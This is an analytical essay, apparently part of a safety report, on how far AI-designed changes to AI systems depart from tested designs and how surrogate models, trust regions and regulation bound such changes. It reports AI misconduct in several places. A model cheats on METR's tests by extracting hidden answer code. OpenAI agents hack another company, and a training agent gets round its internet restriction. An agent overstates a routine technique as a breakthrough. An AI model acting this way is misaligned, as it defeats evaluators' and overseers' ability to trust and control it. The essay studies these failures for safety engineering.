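Agents may stay close to known methods only because nobody has told them not to. He et al. added three rules to their editing loop. One favoured kinds of change that the model had neglected, and another rejected proposals too similar to recent ones. The third undid recent changes if too much of their gain failed to appear on a separate test. With all three rules, the final mix of changes was as diverse as 5.5 equally common kinds, instead of 3.3. Progress on the model's own target was less than 2 per cent slower on average.

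Zhong and colleagues instead instructed the agent to read widely before starting, to act as a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on hyperparameter tuning, and to ask itself every hour whether a domain expert would find its current work interesting. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its average improvement over the published results from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent, and its ideas became more varied.

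In the clearest example, a task about electricity grids, the agent trained the network to obey Kirchhoff's laws of electric circuits directly, because the error it had to reduce followed from those laws. This cut the error by 91 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without the instructions. The idea is textbook physics, so even this departure drew on human knowledge. But the instructions roughly doubled the gains, which gives developers who want higher scores a reason to ask for less conventional designs, so it would be unwise to base a safety argument on what the agents do by default.

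### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

The best-known claim that an AI designer went beyond human designs concerns ASI-Arch, a system that searched for new forms of *linear attention* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*). Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention instead carries forward a fixed-size summary, so doubling the length only doubles the work.

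Each round of the search starts from one of the ten best designs so far, with four lower-ranked designs for reference. A language model also receives notes on about three relevant ideas from human papers, then explains a proposed change and writes the code. Other checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain obvious errors. The system then trains a small network with the new design and gives it a score:

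score = (loss improvement + benchmark improvement + judge's mark) / 3

The first two terms level off, so one very large gain can't dominate the result. The judge is another language model, which scores qualities such as novelty and elegance. Finally, a language model writes an analysis of the result for use in later rounds.

The search tested 1,773 designs in networks with 20 million weights. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers, and passed the other checks. Xu's team retested about 150 of them with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art, meaning that they did best under the team's own test conditions. The team then trained five with 1.3 billion weights:

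| Design | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 50.46% |
| DeltaNet (human) | 51.04% |
| Mamba2 (human) | 51.38% |
| Weakest of the five from ASI-Arch | 51.11% |
| Best of the five from ASI-Arch | 52.01% |

The best design gained 0.97 percentage points over DeltaNet, almost three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. But these differences are small. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet here, even though it ranks higher on the judge's marking scale, with 10 points to DeltaNet's 5. The five new designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that the search had used, but 0.29 on tests it had not used.

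The count of 105 comes from an even easier setting, in which networks with 340 million weights were trained on one billion tokens. That is about three tokens per weight, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. An advantage over DeltaNet after so little training might disappear with more.

All these figures come from the system's developers. They reran a shortened search twice with another language model and saw similar progress both times. They also published the code and all 105 designs, so other researchers can check the results.

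Even if the results hold up, the designs contain few new components. A language model traced the ideas in the 105 designs to their sources and attributed 48.6 per cent to human papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6 per cent to original invention. Across all the designs tested, the share of original ideas was 10.1 per cent. The successful designs mostly used gates (which control how much of a signal passes) and convolutions (which mix neighbouring tokens), both standard components.

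### Search spaces that a language model writes

Earlier programs for designing networks chose from a list of options that people had written. ASI-Arch has no such list, but its designs must still fit a fixed training program and keep the low compute requirements of linear attention.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, a system in which a language model defines the search space. The model designs a complete network for a task, then divides it into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight alternative parts for each. A conventional search algorithm then looks for the best combination. With 20 slots and eight alternatives for each, there are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, and the algorithm tests at most 160.

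AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, with one run per task. On one image task, the language model's own design had an error rate of 45.1 per cent, and searching the menu lowered it to 38.7 per cent. Jeong and colleagues also let the search insert extra operations between the main parts, because human designers often wouldn't think of adding them.

A menu of this kind is easier to map than freely written code, because each slot is an axis on which an engineer can plot results. But the language model writes a new menu for every task, so an engineer can learn little about one task from tests on another. At the other extreme, AutoML-Zero (2020) built learning programs using only basic mathematical operations, an approach that Jeong and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical.

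Automated design departed from human practice well before language models. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The circuit had no clock, and some parts of the chip affected its output without being wired to it. The circuit worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip.

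Thompson's search began with random circuits and had no human designs to imitate. Language models have read many human designs, which may be why their own designs stay close to them. A study by He and colleagues found that as edits became more alike, their descriptions also moved closer to the summaries of published papers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Who decides whether a design is new?

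In several of these studies, an AI system judged novelty, and AI agents can be poor judges of it. Zhong and colleagues report that Claude Code presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough. In the study by Li and colleagues, people rechecked every solution that Claude had labelled novel, so an inflated label would not have survived. Nobody rechecked the other solutions in the same way, so the count would still omit any novel solution that Claude had classed as ordinary.

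Distances between texts are also an imperfect measure, because they depend partly on how someone describes an idea. He et al. checked their measure of similarity to published papers against human judgements of novelty and found only moderate agreement. The distances that Tang and Yang used may have the same weakness.

Whether a change is a new component or a new combination of known ones depends on how finely someone divides a design into parts. The change to reinforcement learning in Athanor could count as a small new component, or as a combination of two known ways of picking words. If the parts are as basic as addition and multiplication, every neural network is a combination of familiar parts.

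The main problem for an engineer using a map is that these studies compare designs with what people have published or would find original, while the safety of a modification depends on how close the design is to ones already tested. The 111 stacked solutions count as unoriginal, but some of those stacks may never have been tested. An original idea could also have little effect on any outcome that matters.

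Subject to these doubts, the evidence suggests that AI designers rarely introduce new components, unless components are defined very finely. They constantly make new combinations, which account for most of their successes. They can also create new search spaces, which are sometimes productive, but so far this has happened mainly in systems that researchers built for the purpose.

### Are designs made of familiar parts predictable?

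Even if a designer mostly combines known parts, tests of those parts may not predict the result. In the trials that Ning and colleagues recorded, 45 of the 1,197 changes improved on the best result so far, 592 ran properly without improving it, and 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. Familiar techniques therefore often failed to produce a working design within the rules. However, the starting programs were already good, and the agents may have submitted some changes as long shots.

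The effect of a known part also varies with the network it is in. Xu and colleagues derived general rules from patterns in their 105 designs and applied them to three other kinds of network. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 percentage points in GLA, 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in HGRN2. These figures are for variants that the team selected, so a typical variant may have gained less.

The three rules that He and colleagues added to their editing loop allow a more exact check, because the researchers tested every combination. They measured how much of the gain on the model's own target also appeared on a separate test. Call the rule that favours neglected changes A, the rule against repetition B and the rule that undoes changes C. The last column adds up the separate effects of the rules:

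| Rules in use | Measured share | Prediction from single rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | |
| A | 0.58 | |
| B | 0.61 | |
| C | 0.67 | |
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| A, B and C | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Based on the tests of single rules, 98 per cent of the gain should have carried over, but only 79 per cent did. The tests of pairs help to correct this prediction. The three pairs fell short of their own predictions by 4, 7 and 9 percentage points, and subtracting these shortfalls from 98 per cent gives 78 per cent, close to the measured result.

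The correction was less accurate for another outcome, the fraction by which the variety of edits fell during a run. The prediction from the single rules was 0.04, the corrected prediction was 0.29, and the measured value was 0.21. These results also come from a single experiment with three parts of a search procedure, and chance could explain some of the smaller gaps.

If groups of three or more techniques never had any extra effect, an engineer could predict all billion combinations of 30 techniques from only 466 tests: one with no techniques, 30 with one and 435 with two. Allowing for interactions among up to three techniques raises the number to 4,526, and allowing for up to six, the most that NIST found in its failure reports, raises it to 768,212. Familiar parts can therefore make a design predictable if interactions involve only a few parts at a time, but someone has to establish this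 separately for each outcome.

A prediction of a system's average score would also leave much about its abilities unknown. The assistant that the Athanor agents built and the official one had nearly the same average on the six tasks. But in the final measurements, the agents' version scored 95.6 on tasks that require a series of actions and 63.0 on logic puzzles, whereas the official version scored 81.8 and 79.5.

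## What happens when a designer searches a map for its best prediction?

Testing a design usually takes far longer than predicting its result, so engineers often fit a *surrogate model*, a function that predicts the outcomes of untested designs from existing test results. An AI designer can use this model to score thousands of candidates and then build the one with the highest predicted score. Even if the predictions are right on average, the prediction for the chosen design is probably too high.

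### Why the winner disappoints

A design can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimated it, and usually both are true. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate, even if no individual estimate is biased.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the designs are equally good. Suppose every design has a true score of 0, and each prediction has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction is then simply the largest error:

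| Candidates | Average overestimate of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A safety margin that is wide enough for one design may therefore be too narrow for the best design found by a search. Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 1.5 per cent of requests, and every candidate's true rate is 2 per cent. The predictions have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the engineer accepts a design only if its predicted rate is at least two standard errors below the limit. A single design picked in advance would have about a 1 in 740 chance of passing. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 74 per cent.

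Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller. In a correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Suppose the true scores have an average of 0 and a variance of V, the errors have a variance of W, and both are normal and independent. A design with a predicted score of s then has an expected true score of

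s × V/(V + W)

If V and W are equal, an engineer should halve the winner's predicted score. The search is still useful, because the winner is probably better than an average design. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the true scores vary and uses that estimate to correct each predicted score.

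### Searching beyond the data

The simple correction assumes that prediction errors are about the same size for every candidate, but surrogate models are usually less accurate for designs unlike those in their data. Suppose 2,000 candidates all have a true score of 0. Half resemble the tested designs, and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other half are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction averages about 0.3 among the familiar designs and 3.2 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will almost always choose an unfamiliar design.

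*Offline model-based optimisation* means searching for a better design using only existing test results. Researchers use it where new tests are expensive or dangerous, as they can be for proteins, materials and aircraft. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) explains that to find a protein with a property value nobody has observed, a search must consider proteins unlike those in the data, for which the model's predictions are least trustworthy. The problem is mild if the protein only needs to melt at a temperature one degree higher, and severe if it has to catalyse a reaction no known protein can.

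Gradient ascent, a common search method, starts from a tested design and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that if a design has many parameters and few combinations of them work, the model's errors can lead this search to a design that has a high predicted score but does not work.

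Their remedy, a *conservative objective model*, is a surrogate model trained to be pessimistic about the designs that a search would reach. During training, Trabucco and colleagues run the search for 50 steps from tested designs and add a penalty to the usual squared error:

penalty = α × (average prediction for designs the search reaches − average prediction for tested designs)

With a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes at a limited rate as the design changes, that the surrogate model follows a simplified theory of how neural networks learn, and that the search takes no more steps than it did in training. The guarantee covers only the average, so the model may still overestimate a particular design. Choosing α is also difficult because the search never leaves the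 tested designs if α is too large.

Trabucco and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. In one, designing the body shape of a simulated walking robot, ordinary gradient ascent reached a top score of only 0.293, while the best design in the data scored 0.565. The conservative model beat the best design in the data on every task, but on the three biological tasks it did about as well as ordinary gradient ascent. Each method's score is for the best of its 128 proposed designs, and an engineer would have to test all 128 to find it.

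*Conformal prediction* instead gives each prediction a range. Suppose an engineer holds back 99 tests when fitting a surrogate model, then measures the model's error on each. If a new design comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99, and the engineer can use that error as the margin on either side of the prediction.

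This reasoning fails if a search chose the new design because of its prediction. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, repaired it by weighting each tested design by

w = probability that the search proposes it / probability that the original sampling produced it

This method is like reweighting test questions to match the mix of questions that come up in use. But the search also depends on the test results, so the method recalculates the weights as if the engineer had replaced each tested design in turn with the new one.

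The resulting ranges contain the true outcome at least as often as the engineer specifies, such as 90 per cent of the time, for any surrogate model and any number of tests. The theorem assumes that the original tests were independent draws from one source, that the relation between designs and outcomes stays the same, and that the search never proposes a design that the original sampling could not have produced. The engineer must also know or estimate both probabilities in the formula.

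Fannjiang and colleagues checked the method on a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, fitting surrogate models to between 96 and 384 of them. The ranges contained the true brightness about as often as guaranteed, but they widened as the search favoured high predictions more strongly. At the strongest setting, when the models were fitted to 96 or 192 proteins, many ranges covered every brightness in the set. In another experiment, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, more than 17 per cent of the designs at the strongest setting had an infinitely wide range. A cautious engineer can use these ranges to reject such designs.

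The 90 per cent is an average over many repetitions and does not apply to each design separately. If an engineer calculates ranges for 1,000 designs, about 100 may miss the true outcome. Picking the design with the most attractive range tends to favour these misses, unless the weights also account for that choice.

An AI designer that writes code freely would make the theorem's conditions hard to meet. Engineers can't easily calculate how likely the designer was to write a particular program. If the designer introduces a new component, the original sampling could not have produced the design, so the theorem does not apply.

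### When the true score starts to fall

Developers face the same problem when they train language models to give responses that people like. They ask people to compare pairs of responses and fit a *reward model*, a surrogate for people's judgement that predicts which response they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimise harder against a reward model. Asking enough people to judge responses would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to those labels.

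They optimised against the small models using reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(p/q) over the optimised model's responses. Here p is the probability of a response after optimisation and q is its probability before. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

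best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward rises until d = α/2β and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000 before seeing them.

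Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true reward. With such errors, the response with the highest predicted reward tends to fall short of its prediction, but a higher predicted reward still means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may go on favouring length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original version had only the same effect as stopping earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings.

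Later researchers found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well when GPT-4's judgements were used as a proxy for the true reward, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so the exact form of the law is uncertain.

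Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain. In a simplified mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm.

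In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-weight model supplied the labels in place of people. When the labels contained no random errors, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak reward, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent, so developers need far more data to raise the peak reward substantially.

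Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover language models that deliberately manipulate their reward model, because the models they studied were not capable enough to do so. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### One model with three scores

More capable models can exploit the test itself, as some agents did in the study by Li and colleagues. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated:

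| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

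METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Whether Sol ranks above or below that figure depends on the scoring rule. High scores are also unstable because only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other models.

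A designer who picks the model that passes the most tests will favour models that cheat if cheating counts as a pass. If detected cheating counts as a failure, the designer may favour models whose cheating goes undetected. METR has a related worry that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned during training to hide them.

### Testing the winner again

Engineers can remove much of the overestimate by testing the chosen design again. The search favoured that design partly because of the error in its prediction, but a new, independent test has its own error, which averages zero. In the example of 1,000 equally good designs, one extra test reduces the winner's average overestimate from 3.2 standard deviations to zero. This works only if the engineer accepts the new result, whatever it is. If she retests ten designs with the same size of error and reports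 the best result, the average overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations.

New tests can also help during the search. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers divided the optimisation into k equal rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, their formula implies that the true reward rises by

βd log k

This reduces the harm from searching beyond the range of the data, but not the part of the overestimate that comes from selecting on random errors, which affects α.

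This is a good reply to the objection when engineers can test designs cheaply and safely, but a new test corrects the estimate only for the outcomes it measures. Suppose people's ratings of an assistant are the sum of its helpfulness and its flattery, which vary independently across 1,000 versions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The version with the highest rating scores about 4.6 points above average, and on average half of that comes from flattery. A second test of the ratings will give 4.6 again, because the first contained no error, so engineers have to measure flattery separately to find out how much it contributed.

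Protein designers face a similar choice between tests. Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that tests of hundreds of thousands of proteins usually measure only a biased stand-in for the property the designer wants. For an enzyme, the stand-in might be how many cells survive with it. Tests that measure the property directly can cover at most a few thousand proteins.

Gao and colleagues make the same point about human judgement, since people sometimes choose a response that only looks like what they want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Collecting more of the same feedback would probably have given it the same high score.

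## Can modifications be kept close enough to tested designs?

A surrogate model's predictions are most likely to be wrong for designs far from those already tested. One remedy is to limit how much designers can change a design before testing again. *Trust-region methods*, which go back to work by Kenneth Levenberg and Donald Marquardt in the mid-twentieth century, do this by using the model's predictions only within a zone around the current design.

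### One step of a trust-region search

Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I*, set out the basic algorithm. It begins with a tested design and a radius, then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model that is accurate near the current design.
2. Find a design within the radius that the model predicts will do much better.
3. Test that design and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain.
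4. Keep the new design if this ratio is high enough, and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Enlarge or shrink the radius, depending on how good the prediction was.

*Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) gives typical settings. A ratio below 0.25 cuts the radius to a quarter. A ratio above 0.75 doubles it, if the step reached the edge of the zone. The engineer rejects the new design if the ratio is at or below a chosen threshold between 0 and just under 0.25.

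Suppose the radius is 1, the predicted gain is 2.0 and the actual gain is 0.4. The ratio is 0.4/2.0 = 0.2, so the radius shrinks to 0.25. If the threshold is 0.1, the engineer keeps the new design, since it is still an improvement, and searches a smaller zone around it. If the threshold is 0.2, she goes back to the old one.

Suppose she goes back and tries a step of 0.25 in the same direction. If the model predicts a steady slope, the predicted gain is a quarter of 2.0, or 0.5. Many analyses assume the model's error shrinks with the square of the radius. The error was 1.6 before, so it would be a sixteenth of that, or 0.1. The actual gain is then 0.4, the same as before but from a step a quarter as long. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is 0.8, so the radius doubles to 0.5.

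Rieussec and Bastin prove that, for a broad class of rules for changing the radius, the slope at the current design eventually falls to zero. The number of steps needed to bring it below a small value ε is at most proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε can take four times as many steps. The proof of this bound assumes that the slope changes at a limited rate from one design to the next.

These theorems describe only where the search ends up. The algorithm has to test a bad design before rejecting it. If the actual gain in the example had been −50, the algorithm would have returned to the old design and the theorems would still hold, but any harm from the test would already have happened.

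That matters little when the test is a computer simulation, but a test of an AI agent can affect other people. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training without internet access got round the restriction to query a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

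### Limiting the change in behaviour

A trust region can limit how much a system's behaviour changes instead of how much its settings change. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) presents TRPO, a method that seeks a better policy while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies. As in reward-model training, KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed.

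TRPO began with a guarantee that no update would make the policy worse. That guarantee depends on the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation, and it would allow only very small steps. The practical algorithm is an approximation that takes larger steps. It limits the average divergence across situations, so a policy could change completely in a rare situation without exceeding the limit.

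*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows how much performance such a step could lose in the worst case. If δ is the limit on the average divergence, the loss in total reward is at most

√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

γ is the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later, and ε is the largest average difference, in any situation, between the value of the new policy's actions and the old policy's. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the loss is 140. If each action earns between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 100, so a limit of 140 rules out no possible loss. The paper notes that these steps usually do improve the policy in practice, which is a good reason to use them to improve performance but doesn't guarantee safety.

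### Small maps of large spaces

*Bayesian optimisation* uses a surrogate model to predict each untested design's outcome and give a range of likely outcomes, then uses both to choose the next test. With many parameters, a search guided by a single model of the whole space tends to explore too many unfamiliar regions. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson et al., 2019) therefore introduced TuRBO, which instead uses several local models, each with its own box-shaped trust region.

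*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) explains that each box has counters for successes and failures in a row. In the settings listed in *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), a box starts with sides of 0.8, which double after three successes in a row and halve after a run of failures. Seven halvings from the starting size bring the sides below the minimum of about 0.008. With 20 parameters, a box with sides of 0.8 contains about 1.2 per cent of a cube with sides of 1. After one halving, it contains about one hundred-millionth of the cube.

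TuRBO counts any test that improves on earlier results as a success, without comparing the actual gain with the predicted one. When a box becomes too small, the algorithm discards it and starts a new one elsewhere. This helps it find better designs, but regularly takes the search outside the area it has already tested. Researchers are still working on how to share information between the boxes, and *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) describes combining local search with a consistent overall model as an unsolved problem.

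### Testing only designs that should be safe

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to make every trial safe. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, the engineer sets a threshold h that every tested design must meet, supplies at least one design known to be safe, and gives a number L that limits how fast the outcome can change. The algorithm then treats an untested design x′ as safe if

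lower bound at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

for some design x that it already considers safe. The lower bound is the bottom of the surrogate model's range for x.

Suppose a language model must refuse at least 90 per cent of a set of harmful requests. The lower bound on the current design's refusal rate is 96 per cent, and L is 20 percentage points per unit of distance. The algorithm may then test designs up to (96 − 90)/20 = 0.3 away. If it tests one at that distance and finds a lower bound of 94 per cent, it can move another 0.2. If the lower bound there is only 91 per cent, it can move 0.05 further.

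SafeOpt tests the design with the most uncertain outcome among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once and uses it to tune robots.

The guarantee depends on L being large enough. If the true value in the example is 40, a design 0.3 away might refuse only 84 per cent of the requests, and the first trial could break the limit. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) reviewed 18 algorithms for safe search and listed how to estimate an unknown L as an open question. If changing a single weight can break an AI system, L may have to be very large. With L = 10,000, the safe distance in the example shrinks from 0.3 to 0.0006.

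Some versions don't require L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes one for tuning the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. A design counts as safe if the low end of the surrogate model's range for the outcome is above the threshold. But the model calculates that range by assuming how smoothly the outcome varies between designs, so the engineer still needs to get that assumption right.

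SafeOpt also becomes harder to run as parameters are added, because it must track the boundary of the safe set. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) avoids this by searching along one line at a time. On a line, the safe set is an interval that can grow only at its two ends.

All these methods need a measure of distance between designs, which is hard to define when an AI designer edits code. An acceptance test is easier to apply to such edits. The rule that undid changes in He and colleagues' editing loop resembles the ratio of actual to predicted gain in a trust-region search, but with the gain on the model's own target in place of the predicted gain. The rule had no radius to limit the size of a change, so the loop could reject a change only after making it.

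### What counts as a small change?

Counting or measuring the changed weights can be a badly misleading guide to how much a network's behavior has changed. Deleting one of Mistral-7B's seven billion weights reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Yet reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes almost every weight in the layer and leaves the network's answers exactly the same.

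A limit on outputs, like TRPO's, is closer to what users notice, but it can miss a change in rare behaviour. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in a million decisions, and an update makes this once in a thousand while keeping the other actions in the same proportions. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999) = 0.006

A limit of 0.01 would allow this update, even though the harmful action is now a thousand times as common.

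The compute used to modify a model is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changes. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 200,000 times fewer operations. Yet fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

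The number of changed lines of code is no better a measure of closeness. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model overnight. The model learned to write sexually explicit text because raters had been told to give such text very low marks. The error also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent.

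Ideally, an engineer would measure the distance between a modified design and a tested one by how much every important outcome changes. But that requires testing all those outcomes, after which she would no longer need a distance to tell her which changes are safe. A measure that requires less testing is useful only if small distances reliably go with small changes in the outcomes. This is another smoothness assumption, and someone has to check it separately for each kind of modification.

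### A hundred small steps

Even with a good measure of distance, checking each change only against the previous design limits the size of each step, not the total distance from the original design. Suppose each of 100 changes moves a design by 0.01 in a space one unit wide. The design typically ends up about 0.1 from where it started if the directions are random and independent, but 1 unit away if they are all the same. An AI designer pursuing a higher score will tend to keep going in whatever direction has been raising the score.

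KL divergence grows even faster, because for small changes it is proportional to the square of the distance. A hundred steps, each with a KL divergence of 0.01, produce a total divergence of about 1 if their directions are unrelated, but about 100 if they all go in the same direction.

Developers don't always want to limit the total change to a model. When they train language models by reinforcement learning, they often limit each update and also penalise the model for moving away from its original version. DAPO, a 2025 training method for reasoning models, limits each update but drops the penalty. Its developers argued that a reasoning model may need to move far from its original version.

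Drift is also hard to detect one step at a time. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of certain requests, and each change adds 0.05 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one such increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 640,000 requests for each version. After 20 changes the rate has doubled to 2 per cent, and detecting the difference from the original takes only about 2,300 requests for each version. Engineers should therefore compare new versions with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

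They also need to repeat the full set of tests from time to time. If a full test covers 50 outcomes with 3,000 trials each, it takes 150,000 trials. Over 100 changes, the cost depends on how often engineers repeat it:

| Full test after | Trials | Most changes between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 15 million | 1 |
| Every 10 changes | 1.5 million | 10 |
| All 100 changes | 150,000 | 100 |

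If a full test takes a week and an AI designer makes 100 changes a year, testing every change would take nearly two years. Testing only after every tenth change would take ten weeks. When one of these tests fails, engineers can test intermediate versions to find the cause. This takes up to four more full tests if one of the ten changes caused the failure, but if all ten contributed a little, there is no single change to remove.

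### Envelopes in law and company policy

Medicines regulators have used a similar idea for years. Under ICH Q8, an international guideline on developing medicines (revised in 2009), a manufacturer can propose a "design space", meaning the combinations of materials and process settings that it has shown to give a product of acceptable quality. Once the regulator approves the design space, working within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally requires regulatory approval.

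Under the guideline, a manufacturer can't define a design space by finding an acceptable range for each setting separately and combining the ranges, because the settings can interact. It can run its experiments at small scale, but must then justify applying the results to full production.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. According to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. The FDA therefore approves both the kind of change and the test that each change must pass.

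The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a compute threshold for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

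| Rule | What it fixes in advance | What happens outside those limits |
|---|---|---|
| ICH Q8 | Combinations of materials and settings | The change normally needs approval |
| FDA plan | Kinds of change and how to test them | The maker may need a new application |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned in the first assessment | A new assessment, if compliance or purpose is affected |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | A third of the original compute | The modifier becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification |

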